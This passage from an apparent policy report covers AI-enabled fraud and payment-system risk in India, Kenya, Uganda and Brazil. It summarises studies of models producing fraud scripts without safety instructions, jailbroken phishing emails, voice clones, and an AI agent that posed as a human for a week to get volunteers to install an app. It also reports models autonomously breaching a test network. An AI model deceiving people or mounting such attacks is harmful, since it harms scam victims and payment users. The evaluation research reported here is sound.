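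AI can also write the scam messages. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, gave six commercial language models 160 prompts for Nigerian scams such as fake bank alerts and SIM-swap scripts. Without safety instructions, the models produced usable fraud material for between 21 and 99 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model. A general instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the rate to below 5 per cent for four of the six. But a criminal who buys direct access to a model chooses its instructions, so the higher rates are more relevant. A single researcher scored the answers, and most of the models were small or old.

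Text that is good enough for a scammer to send may not persuade the recipient. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested 268 AI-written emails on 108 older Californians who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve of them, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. The experiment shows that AI-written emails can get people to click, but it had no human-written emails for comparison, and clicking on an offer of free coffee does not show that someone would send money.

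None of these experiments tested persuasion in Swahili, Hausa or Hindi. Uduimoh and colleagues worked only in English and left out Nigerian Pidgin, which scammers use. Research in smaller languages has mostly concerned detection, as in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa* (2025), which covers a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries. Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* that English and other widely used languages dominate even the detection research on scam calls.

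Translation helps foreign gangs most, since a Kenyan gang already speaks Swahili. The compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to write in Arabic, French and Portuguese, which are widely spoken in Africa, as well as in Cantonese, Spanish and Italian. Current models also write fluent Hindi and Swahili, so the lack of experiments in those languages is no reason to think their speakers are safe.

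Voice cloning copies a particular person's speech from a short recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a study in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in about 80 per cent of trials, but recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time. Knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants recognised the clone of a professor they knew in only 37 per cent of cases, although most studies put accuracy between 60 and 80 per cent.

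Fake voices may also make people distrust real ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Choong, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people. Listeners identified 71.2 per cent of fake recordings, about the same as in a 2021 study, even though the software had improved. But they accepted only 64.1 per cent of genuine recordings as real, down from 72.7 per cent. A migrant who has learned to doubt voices may refuse to send money to a sister who really does need it for a hospital.

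These tests may overstate people's ability to detect AI voices, since someone answering the phone is not expecting to judge whether the voice is real. The voices also vary. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners sorted human from AI scam calls correctly only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, partly because the AI voices hesitated and breathed while some human ones sounded flat. The wrong-transfer caller and the fake policeman pose as people the victim does not know, so they need a convincing voice but not a cloned one. Cloning matters more when the scammer imitates a relative or somebody famous.

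AI can also carry on the conversation with the target. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) reports a test in which an automated caller rang 240 people playing company secretaries with invented secrets to protect. It got sensitive information out of 124 of them, or 52 per cent. Of the 60 people told only to act professionally, 46 gave something away, and the rate fell as the instructions about secrecy became more explicit. Participants had little to lose by giving up the information, because the secrets were not their own.

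Gressel and colleagues tested a longer deception. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with a human and an AI agent, believing both were human. The agent split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and waited before it answered. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) complied with the AI's request and four (18 per cent) with the human's. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

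The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and they recommended a different app from the agent's, so the gap between the agent and humans might be smaller if the humans were professional scammers. Installing a free app also costs nothing, unlike the payments scammers seek. Still, the agent kept up its false identity for a week using models that are now several generations old.

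### Whether small balances protected poor people

Suppose, using invented figures in the profit formula, that 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed, each success takes $40, nobody recovers any money and there are no set-up costs. Each attempt then brings in an average of $0.20 (0.005 × $40). On average, a scammer would lose 80 cents on a call made by a person if it costs $1, and make 15 cents on an automated call that costs 5 cents.

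Scammers pursued poor people long before the current AI tools existed, which is evidence against the idea that small balances made them unprofitable to rob until AI removed that protection. Innovations for Poverty Action's *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud* reports that one in three mobile money users in Uganda said in 2020 that fraudsters had targeted them. Its *Can providing information to consumers about scams mitigate victimization?* reports that 56 per cent of respondents to a phone survey in Kenya had faced phishing by call or text. The older scams must have cost much less than $1 an attempt, or succeeded more often.

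The table shows two ways to keep costs down without AI. In the first, a caller who would otherwise earn $1.20 an hour makes eight calls an hour, so each call takes 15 cents' worth of time. In the second, a fraudster sends texts at 1 cent each and makes $1 calls only to the 2 per cent of recipients who reply, a tenth of whom pay.

| Method (all figures invented) | Cost per person tried | Takings per person tried | Profit per person tried |
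|---|---|---|---|
| Human call at $1 | $1.00 | $0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Human call by someone with low earnings | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
| Bulk text, then human calls to those who reply | $0.03 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| Automated call | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.15 |

Human callers already profit from these methods, and automation triples the profit on each person called. The increase in volume makes a bigger difference. At eight calls an hour, a human caller makes 40 cents an hour above ordinary earnings, while software that made 10,000 calls a day would bring in $1,500 a day.

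Small balances probably gave more protection against long scams. Suppose a fake arrest takes three people a full day, each is paid $10, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. The gang then spends $600 for every victim who pays, so it would lose money targeting people with $40. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scammers dropped poorer people early to save their effort for richer ones. If software could do the same work for $1 an attempt with the same success rate, victims with more than $20 would become profitable.

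That had not happened when Gressel and colleagues finished their interviews in 2025. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI access, and that senior staff handled the final request for money themselves. AI prices have been falling, but a gang still has to obtain phone lines, messaging accounts and mule accounts, which the authorities can shut down. By February 2025 India had blocked more than 781,000 SIM cards that police had reported and 83,668 WhatsApp accounts used for digital arrest.

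### Deepfake adverts in Kenya and Nigeria

Many of the documented deepfakes aimed at ordinary customers in Kenya and Nigeria are advertisements, which can each reach thousands of people. *How to Avoid Fuliza Deepfake Scams* (Musoba, 2026) describes videos in which a man who looks and sounds like a senior company executive promises to double the viewer's limit on Fuliza, M-Pesa's overdraft. The average Fuliza loan is about 218 shillings ($1.70), so many customers are borrowing for daily needs and would welcome a higher limit.

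A "Learn more" button leads to a copy of a real company's website, which asks for a phone number, an identity number and sometimes a PIN or one-time code. The page then demands a small "activation" or "processing" fee, and further fees until the victim stops paying. These payments are authorised fraud, but with the PIN and the code the thief can also take over the account. Only interested people click on the advert, so the scammers do not have to search for targets.

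In 2025, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check examined a similar Facebook advert, which appeared to show a well-known Kenyan television journalist interviewing a businessperson about an investment that would turn 32,000 shillings into 130,000 a week. The real interview, from August 2024, was about politics. Africa Check found at least 12 active versions with more than 286,000 views, though view counts do not measure how many people paid. *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants* (Oluwasanya, 2026) notes that in Nigeria, a pastor and the businesswoman Ibukun Awosika have both warned the public about scammers using their likenesses.

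The evidence on AI's role in digital arrest scams is less clear. NITI Aayog mentions doctored videos, but the scam can work with only a uniform, a plausible backdrop and a forged warrant, all of which gangs had before deepfakes became cheap.

### What awareness campaigns achieve

Roy and colleagues ran the best trial of scam training in India. They randomly assigned 3,000 people to three groups. One group played a 15-minute game that simulates scams and explains the scammer's tactics, another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the third played an unrelated game. Everyone judged five scam and five genuine scenarios before and after. The scam game improved people's ability to spot scams by a moderate amount, and the videos and tips improved it by less. The improvement was still there 21 days later.

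Both kinds of training also made people more suspicious of genuine offers at first, but this had worn off by the follow-up. Roy and colleagues note that an earlier study found the same reaction. The trial tested recognition in a calm setting, without threats of prison, and did not measure whether players lost less money afterwards. The Kenyan message test led its researchers to conclude that information campaigns may work less well than people had thought, according to Innovations for Poverty Action.

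Roy and colleagues cite a survey in which Indian users received an average of 12 scam messages a day. At that rate, even someone who misjudged only one in a hundred would believe a scam about every eight days.

India has warned the public widely about digital arrest scams. The prime minister spoke about them on the radio in October 2024, and phone companies play a warning in regional languages in place of the ringing tone, seven or eight times a day. Digital arrest cases fell by 86 per cent in 2025 and losses by 66.4 per cent, according to ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026), and a home ministry official attributes the decline to public awareness.

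The fall in cases is hard to reconcile with the ministry's earlier figures. An 86 per cent drop from 123,672 would leave about 17,300 cases for all of 2025, but the ministry had already counted 17,718 by the end of February. Officials may have stopped including related crimes. Losses fell much less than cases, which would fit a narrower count that left out smaller frauds. Some of the improvement is probably real, but India was also blocking accounts and faked phone numbers at the time, so the effect of the publicity cannot be separated from the effect of those measures.

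Some campaigns teach people to recognise AI content, but Oluwasanya's survey of migrants is weak evidence that this makes them less vulnerable to scams. Respondents who were confident that they could recognise AI content scored as less vulnerable, but low confidence was itself part of the vulnerability score, along with worry about scams, recent targeting and little effort to check messages. Oluwasanya found that low confidence, recent targeting and little checking predicted the score, which they were bound to do because they were part of it. The survey was not an experiment, and it did not test whether anyone could recognise AI content. It had only 31 respondents, all graduates and 97 per cent Nigerian, whom Oluwasanya reached through friends and colleagues.

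The survey also reported that nearly a quarter of respondents had recently been targets of AI-enabled scams, but the question covered any scam involving a relative or contact at home, whether or not it used AI. The survey found that sending money home made no difference, but this is weak evidence because the sample was so small.

People can check a request by another route without recognising AI. Hanging up and ringing the relative or the bank on a known number will expose a cloned voice as easily as a human impostor. Such advice also has to reach people who cannot read it, so Innovations for Poverty Action has tried interactive storytelling in Uganda. The advice to check is hardest to follow during a digital arrest, because the gang tries to keep the victim from ringing anyone.

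## Attacks on the shared systems behind payments and identity

An intruder inside a payment company's computers can send instructions in the name of hundreds of banks, whereas a scam caller has to persuade victims one at a time. Leapfrogging countries are exposed to such intrusions because much of their money moves through very few systems. Kenya depends heavily on one phone operator, and India on one payment switch and one identity database. Small banks often reach these systems through a technology firm that their customers have never heard of. This dependence creates concentration risk, the danger that if one firm fails, everyone who depends on it will fail too.

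### A cash withdrawal and the systems it crosses

Suppose a customer of a small cooperative bank in rural India withdraws 1,000 rupees from a village agent through AePS, the fingerprint service.

1. The agent's terminal sends the Aadhaar number, the fingerprint and the amount to the agent's bank, which forwards them to the switch at the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI).
2. The switch has UIDAI, the identity authority, check the fingerprint.
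3. If UIDAI confirms the match, the switch asks the customer's bank to debit the account. Many small banks rent this connection, so a technology firm's computers receive the request and reply for the bank.
4. The agent counts out the notes. The two banks later settle the debt through their accounts at the Reserve Bank.

India has many banks and agents, but only one UIDAI, one NPCI and one Reserve Bank. The table shows the harm an outage or an intruder could cause at each kind of shared system.

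| Shared system | If it stops | If an intruder can give it orders |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet operator, such as Safaricom | Customers cannot pay, withdraw or check a balance | The intruder could move balances and reset PINs |
| Identity database, such as UIDAI's | Fingerprint withdrawals and many identity checks stop | Strangers could pass as account holders |
| Payment switch, such as NPCI's | Transfers between banks stop | The intruder could send false debits to every member bank |
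| Technology firm that connects small banks | Its clients drop out of the payment system | The intruder could send orders that look like the clients' own |
| Settlement accounts at the central bank | Banks cannot pay what they owe each other | The intruder could drain a bank's own reserves |

Disconnecting a system that an intruder has entered protects the money but stops customers from paying. Operators therefore have to choose between risking theft and halting payments, usually before they know how far the intruder has got.

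### What depends on M-Pesa

M-Pesa handled 37.15 billion transactions in the year to March 2025, or about 100 million a day, worth 105 billion shillings (about $810 million). The next year it handled 46.4 billion transactions worth 41.68 trillion shillings, according to the Kenyan technology site Tech-ish (2026). That is an average of more than 5 million transactions an hour, worth about 4.8 billion shillings. These totals count the same shilling each time it moves, so they measure how much activity an outage would interrupt, not how much money a thief could steal.

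Other networks could carry only part of this traffic. Airtel Money and the banks' apps would keep working, but customers could not move their M-Pesa savings to them during an outage. Safaricom holds 66.8 per cent of Kenya's mobile phone market (Khusoko, 2026), so a failure of its whole network would also block the text messages that carry many banks' one-time codes.

Kenyans still use a lot of cash. Tech-ish reports that M-Pesa earned 36.8 billion shillings from withdrawals in the year to March 2026, about half of what it earned from consumer payments. Withdrawal revenue fell by 1.3 per cent while consumer payment revenue rose by 18.4 per cent. Revenue also depends on fees, so it is an imperfect guide to cash use, but the figures suggest people are increasingly paying directly from their phones.

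When M-Pesa is down, only people who already have cash can fall back on it. Agents cannot safely pay out withdrawals, because nobody can check a customer's balance or transfer the money to the agent. Many households could probably manage for a few hours on the cash they have and on credit from shopkeepers who know them. An outage of several days would be much harder, especially for people with no other account.

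### Thefts and outages that began with a supplier

No publicly known attack has taken down M-Pesa, UIDAI or NPCI for days. In the best-documented incidents, attackers got in through a smaller company with a trusted connection to the payment system.

In Uganda, that company was Pegasus Technologies, which passed payments between banks and mobile wallets. According to Technext (2020) and Quartz, MTN had 55 per cent of the country's mobile money market and Airtel had 35 per cent, both kept their customers' money in escrow accounts at Stanbic Bank, and all three firms used Pegasus.

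On 3 October 2020, thieves broke into Pegasus's systems and had money sent from banks to about 2,000 SIM cards. The head of Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority told the Nile Post that each payment was an ordinary size, and that staff became suspicious only after the payments had gone on for two days. Quartz puts the theft at $3.2 million or more, while unconfirmed figures in Technext add up to roughly $1.2 million. *Ugandan Mobile Money Firm Almost Cleaned Out* reports that Ugandans moved $20 billion through mobile money in 2019, which is about $55 million a day. Even the larger estimate of the theft is about 3 per cent of two days' traffic.

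In response, the companies suspended transfers between banks and wallets. MTN Uganda's *MTN clarifies on the incident related to it's mobile money services* (2020) said that customers' balances were safe and that deposits, withdrawals and payments between people never stopped. If so, the companies bore the loss, and the damage was limited because Pegasus handled only some services. The thieves needed many SIM cards to collect the money, and fraudulent registration can provide them.

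C-Edge Technologies connects India's cooperative and regional rural banks to the national payment systems. On 31 July 2024, NPCI's *Interruption in retail payments* (2024) announced that ransomware, which locks a victim's files to extort a ransom, had possibly hit some of the company's systems, and that NPCI had disconnected C-Edge. Nearly 300 banks lost their connection, about a fifth of the roughly 1,500 such banks in India. Candid.Technology's *Ransomware attack on C-Edge hits 300+ small Indian banks* reports that the outage disrupted both UPI and AePS.

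KPMG (2024) traces the attack to a misconfigured server at Brontoo Technology Solutions, a partner of C-Edge, and attributes it to a criminal group known as RansomEXX. If that is right, a mistake at Brontoo stopped payments at banks that had probably never dealt with the firm. KPMG also reports that NPCI heard of the attack on 26 July, five days before the announcement, whereas Candid.Technology gives 29 July. The date matters because C-Edge may have stayed connected until the announcement.

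DW reports that the banks were offline for about a day, and teiss reports that an outside audit found no spread to the banks' own systems. NPCI's decision to disconnect C-Edge therefore looks sensible, though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. KPMG estimates that the banks accounted for 0.5 to 1 per cent of the country's payment volume. The same share of UPI's traffic in August 2025 would be 3 to 6.5 million payments a day. That is a small share for India, but in a village where most people use the same cooperative bank, the outage could have stopped nearly every digital payment.

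The Brazilian theft was much larger. C&M Software connects financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems when they have no direct connection. Early on 30 June 2025, thieves used valid login details to enter its systems and took money from the reserve accounts of at least six institutions, according to LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America. Banks use these accounts, which are separate from customers' deposits, to pay one another. São Paulo police arrested a C&M employee who they said had sold his login for about 15,000 reais (under $3,000).

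One LACNIC article estimates the loss at $72 million to $550 million, and another at $80 million to $800 million. CryptoSlate's *Hackers steal $140M from Brazilian central bank reserve accounts via partner breach* reports about $140 million. That was close to 800 million reais at the time, so the $800 million figure may be in reais but labeled as dollars. By the time CryptoSlate reported the theft, the thieves had converted an estimated $30 million to $40 million into cryptocurrency.

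The central bank ordered institutions to disconnect from C&M and let the company resume service two days later. Some clients could not process payments until 3 July. C&M's commercial director said its critical systems remained intact, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (2025). This may be true, but the thieves had a login and did not need to damage anything to take the institutions' money.

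Two months later, hackers attacked another Brazilian provider, Sinqia, and tried to move more than $130 million through Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. Sinqia's owner recovered part of the money, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Fintech Firm to Attempt $130 Million Theft via Pix* (2025).

A breach at a company that holds identity records can cause lasting harm even if payments continue. After the 2024 breach at Namibia's national telecoms company, the ransomware group Hunters International published half a million stolen records, in a country of about 3 million people, because the company did not pay a ransom. A bank can reconnect to a payment switch within days, but people in the leaked files cannot easily change their names, dates of birth or identity numbers, so criminals can use these details for years.

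### What AI can now do inside a network

None of these attacks appears to have relied on AI. The best public evidence of what AI could add comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no weak route planted for the model to find. It also followed many standard security practices.

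AISI gave each OpenAI model a goal and let it work without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

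The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version, and no security staff were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, though the models had no login details. But the network had no real users to trick and fewer ways in than most company networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

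The need for a foothold matters less than it might seem for payment suppliers, because attackers can buy access. The C&M thieves did so for a few thousand dollars. An attacker with a bribed employee's login would start with more access than the models had in the test, which measured the rest of the attack.

Criminals already use weaker AI systems. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents cost little to run, and because they search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts, they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes.

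The NCSC found that the weaknesses were all familiar and that good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The agents generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so a company that monitors its systems can detect them easily, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

The NCSC's reassurance and AISI's result are consistent, because the NCSC was describing the tools criminals had in the autumn, while AISI was testing models whose full abilities the public cannot use. It is uncertain how long that difference will last. AISI found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that openly downloadable models had trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on its 2025 cyber tests and that the gap had since narrowed. If a lag of 6 to 10 months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, criminals could download a comparable model between March and July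 2027. But AISI cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

Cheaper attacks would make smaller targets more attractive. Suppose one attempt in 20 succeeds and victims recover a tenth of their losses. Under the profit formula, if skilled human intruders cost $20,000 per attempt, only thefts above about $444,000 are worthwhile. At $168 per attempt, the threshold falls to about $3,700. Apart from the $168, these figures are invented, and real attacks have other costs, such as SIM cards and mule accounts to collect the money. But many savings cooperatives and small lenders hold sums between the two thresholds, and may so far have escaped because they were not worth a skilled intruder's time. Cheaper attacks would change less for large targets such as C&M, which were already worth attacking.

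### Whether shared systems are easier to defend

The NCSC advises organisations to install security updates promptly, remove old accounts, limit what each login can do and watch for unusual activity. After the AISI result, it also told them to reduce what they expose to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A small bank whose only technician has other duties cannot do that. Richer countries have this problem too, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed.

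Sharing a provider can help with the shortage of security staff. Staffing one security post day and night takes about five people on 40-hour weeks, allowing for leave, so 300 small banks would need about 1,500 specialists if each did this separately. A provider that served all of them could do it with a few dozen, pay them properly and install each update once instead of 300 times.

Suppose 300 banks could either run their own connections, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, or share a well-run provider with a 2 per cent chance. Separate connections would lead to about 15 break-ins a year. The shared provider would expose an average of six banks a year, but all 300 would be exposed together, about once every 50 years on average. Customers cope more easily with 15 scattered failures than with one that closes every bank in the district, so the shared provider's lower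 average does not necessarily make it the better choice.

Attackers also have reason to put far more effort into breaking into the provider than into any one bank, because success gives them access to all 300. If this raised the provider's annual risk above 5 per cent, sharing would be worse on both counts. Sharing therefore makes good defence easier but increases the damage when defence is poor. The Indian and Brazilian cases suggest that central institutions may watch the switch more closely than they watch the suppliers connected to it.

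Better AI defences may arrive too late to help. Martin reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers over defenders at first because autonomous defence systems are not yet reliable. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions on security work, but only to approved users. A payment firm in Kampala would need the American company's approval to test its own systems with that version, while an attacker could use an open model without anyone's approval.

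Regulators can also reduce the damage one compromised supplier can do. After the 2025 attacks, Brazil's central bank capped individual transfers at 15,000 reais (about $2,800) for institutions that connect through such suppliers. The Ugandan thieves got past this kind of control by sending many payments of ordinary size, so a cap on each transfer works best alongside an hourly limit on the total a supplier can send. A lower limit at night would have constrained the C&M thieves, who started in the early hours, without affecting many customers.

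Suppliers could also be required to let each bank approve large payments with a key that the supplier does not hold, so that a stolen supplier login would not be enough to send one. A second connection through a different provider would help during outages, but small banks rent their connection because they cannot afford their own, and may struggle to pay for two. A central bank could instead keep a basic emergency connection for all of them, which would restore withdrawals and small payments while it investigated the supplier.

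## Fast payments and the recovery of stolen money

Disconnecting a compromised supplier prevents further theft but does not recover money already stolen. After any theft, whether it began with a supplier, a SIM swap or a scam call, a bank's chance of retrieving the money depends mostly on how quickly it acts. Acting quickly has become harder as payments have become faster and smaller. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), reports that the number of digital payments in India rose 38-fold in a decade while their total value only a little more than tripled. The average payment is therefore less than a tenth of its former size, and no bank could have staff check each one.

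### Why a bank cannot simply take the money back

A payment is final when the payer's bank can no longer cancel it without the recipient's agreement. Card payments stay open to dispute for months, and the merchant often waits a day or more for the money. With UPI or Brazil's Pix, the recipient's bank credits the account within seconds, and the recipient can spend the money at once. Safaricom keeps all M-Pesa accounts on its ledger, so it could move money back, but only if the recipient has not yet spent or withdrawn it.

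Making payments final also protects honest people, such as a shopkeeper who needs to know that a customer cannot cancel the payment after taking the goods. When cancelling is easy, dishonest customers can get payments reversed on false grounds. A provider that receives a fraud complaint therefore does better to freeze the disputed money first and then decide whose it is.

### A theft minute by minute

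The timetable below is hypothetical, but the methods are common. A scammer has persuaded a customer in India to send 100,000 rupees (about $1,100) by UPI.

| Minutes after the payment | The money | The victim and the banks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrives in a mule account | The victim's bank texts an alert |
| 2 | The gang sends 25,000 rupees to each of four accounts at other banks | The victim is still talking to the caller |
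| 10 | Two account holders withdraw cash from a machine or a village agent | The caller hangs up |
| 20 | The other two buy cryptocurrency from an individual who accepts UPI | The victim begins to have doubts |
| 45 | The gang sends the cryptocurrency abroad | The victim rings the bank, which logs a complaint and contacts the recipient's bank |
| 75 | Nothing is left in the gang's accounts | The recipient's bank freezes the first account and looks up the next four |

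Splitting the money makes each payment less conspicuous and forces investigators to send a separate request to each bank. Withdrawing it as cash leaves nothing to freeze. If the gang uses it to buy cryptocurrency, the gang holds the coins and the seller, who may have done nothing wrong, holds the victim's rupees.

The effect of speed can be put in a formula. Suppose half of the stolen money still in the accounts disappears every *h* minutes. If the banks freeze the accounts *t* minutes after the money arrives, the share they catch is

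**2^(−*t*/*h*)**

The table uses an invented value of 20 minutes for *h*. In the last column, the payer's bank holds the payment for an hour before sending it, and a victim who reports within that hour can cancel it.

| Victim reports after | Banks then take | Share caught | Share caught with a one-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 59% | 100% |
| 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 7% | 100% |
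| 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 2% | 13% |
| 1 day | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Freezing stolen money faster mainly helps people who report the theft quickly. It does not help someone like Pushpendra Singh's mother in Haryana, who learned of an AePS theft from her passbook.

### Freezing by complaint and freezing by court order

Since 2021, fraud victims in India have been able to start a freeze on stolen money by calling a national helpline, 1930, or complaining online. The system passes the complaint to the victim's bank and then along the chain of accounts the money moved through, and each bank blocks what it can find. By late 2025, the government credited the system with keeping more than 70 billion rupees (about $800 million) from fraudsters. Victims often need a magistrate's order before the bank releases the blocked money to them.

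Account freezes also affect honest people. Indian shopkeepers have had their whole accounts frozen because a customer paid them with stolen money. Blocking only the disputed sum would still stop that money from moving on, and the shopkeeper could keep buying stock.

If freezing an account requires a court order from the start, the money has usually gone before the order is issued. INTERPOL reports that orders to block a swapped SIM card or freeze an account can take weeks or months. Its 2026 assessment, which draws on a survey of 36 African countries, describes cybercrime units short of staff and tools. Sending money across even one border gives a gang far more time than it needs. Requests for evidence from another country can stall because nobody knows whom to contact, and the region has no common system for exchanging digital evidence.

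Judges have a role because police and governments can also misuse the power to freeze accounts. A law could let a provider hold a disputed sum for, say, three days based on a complaint, and require a court order to hold it any longer. The provider could then act in the first hour without waiting for a judge.

### How much comes back in India

Banks in India reported digital payment frauds involving 35.88 billion rupees (about $400 million) between the 2022 fiscal year and September 2025 and recovered only 6.66 per cent of that money, according to Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026). Recovery rates varied sharply between channels, and internet banking accounted for the largest sum. Such differences are to be expected because a disputed card payment may still be reversible when an account transfer is not.

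The 6.66 per cent recovery rate covers only a small part of the problem. Citizens reported about 2.8 million cyber frauds, worth 229 billion rupees, to the national portal in 2025, according to News On AIR's *Reserve Bank of India suggests new safety measures to prevent digital frauds* (2026). The portal covers many kinds of fraud and relies on victims' reports, so its total is not comparable with the one behind the 6.66 per cent, and the recovery rate for those frauds could be higher or lower.

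In the profit formula, raising *r*, the share of the money that is blocked or recovered, from 6.66 per cent to 50 per cent would nearly double the smallest sum worth stealing. Saving half the money would help victims a great deal, but a fraudster could offset this by halving the cost of each attempt, which AI may well allow.

### Brazil's return mechanism for Pix

Brazil's central bank added a special return mechanism, known by its Portuguese initials as MED, to its Pix payment system in November 2021, a year after Pix opened.

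1. The victim complains to their own bank within 80 days of the payment.
2. That bank notifies the recipient's bank through Pix, and the recipient's bank blocks the disputed amount or whatever is left of it.
3. The two banks have up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent.
4. If they conclude that it was, the recipient's bank returns the blocked money. If the account holds too little, the bank must watch for new deposits and return those as well, for up to 90 days after the payment.

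The mechanism does not cover typing mistakes or disputes over goods, so it is not a general right to cancel payments. It returns only the money the banks find, and neither bank has to make up the difference.

Its main weakness was that it covered only the first account that received the stolen money. If a gang emptied that account within minutes, there was nothing left to return. Published estimates for 2023 and 2024 suggest that less than a tenth of the disputed money came back. That is close to the Indian figure, even though Brazil had a standard procedure that every Pix bank had to follow.

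Since October 2025 the central bank has required banks to put a dispute button in their apps, so victims no longer have to wait for a call centre. A new version of the recovery process, compulsory since February 2026, also follows the money through later accounts and blocks it there. This should help against mule chains, but it cannot recover money that has been withdrawn as cash or converted to cryptocurrency. The further it follows the money, the more likely it is to block funds belonging to someone who sold something to a mule in good faith, so banks have to distinguish accomplices from innocent sellers quickly.

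### Who bears the loss that remains

Recovery takes money back from the thief, while a refund comes from the provider, which can pay it even when the thief has kept everything. Refund rules depend heavily on whether the victim authorised the payment.

| Where | A thief pays with stolen details | The customer is deceived into paying |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The customer loses at most $50 if they report promptly, more if they are late | No general right to a refund |
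| United Kingdom | The bank refunds all but £35 at most, unless the customer was grossly negligent | Banks refund up to £85,000 |
| Brazil | Banks return what they can block, and courts may award more | Banks return what they can block |
| Kenya and Ghana (mobile money terms) | The customer generally bears the loss if the PIN was correct | The customer bears the loss |
| India from January 2027 | Full refund if the bank or another firm was at fault, partial refund of small losses if the customer was careless | Payments made under coercion count as fraud, but not those made through trickery alone |

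American law protects victims of unauthorised transfers well. Customers lose at most $50 if they report a lost card or stolen password within two business days of discovering it. After that the limit rises to $500, and customers who do not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows it can lose everything taken after the 60 days. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, does not raise the limits. They also apply when a caller tricks a customer into revealing a code and uses it to take money, but people who are tricked into sending the money themselves have no comparable protection.

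Since 7 October 2024, banks and payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to refund people who were deceived into making a domestic transfer, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from the refund unless the customer is vulnerable, and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. In the first three months, victims got back 86 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the country's payments regulator.

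Since December 2024, Singapore has required banks that neglect certain anti-phishing duties to cover the customer's loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. A similar rule in Kenya or Nigeria would give phone companies a financial reason to check SIM swaps more carefully.

Mobile money users have much less protection. M-Pesa's terms in Kenya and MTN's in Ghana treat a payment made with the correct PIN as the customer's responsibility. M-Pesa users can ask for a reversal by forwarding the confirmation text to a short number, but neither company promises to refund money that has already gone. The wrong-transfer victim in Ghana who lost 780 cedis would therefore have to rely on the fraudster being slow to move the money. Since 2021 MTN Ghana has required customers to show an identity card when they withdraw cash, which makes collecting stolen money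 riskier but also shuts out people without a card. In Kenya, protection will depend largely on whether the central bank's promised compensation guidelines cover PIN payments.

### India's new liability rules

The Reserve Bank of India issued new rules on 24 June 2026 for seven types of bank, from large commercial banks to rural cooperatives (RBI, 2026). The rules apply to payments from 1 January 2027. The version for rural cooperatives, *Reserve Bank of India (Rural Co-operative Banks)* (RBI, 2026), sets out three outcomes.

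- If the bank was negligent, it refunds the whole loss, even if the customer never reported it.
- If the fault lay with another firm, such as a phone company or payment app, the bank refunds the whole loss as long as the customer reports it within five calendar days. After that, the bank's own policy applies.
- If the customer was negligent, the customer bears the loss until they report it, apart from any compensation due under a new scheme for small losses.

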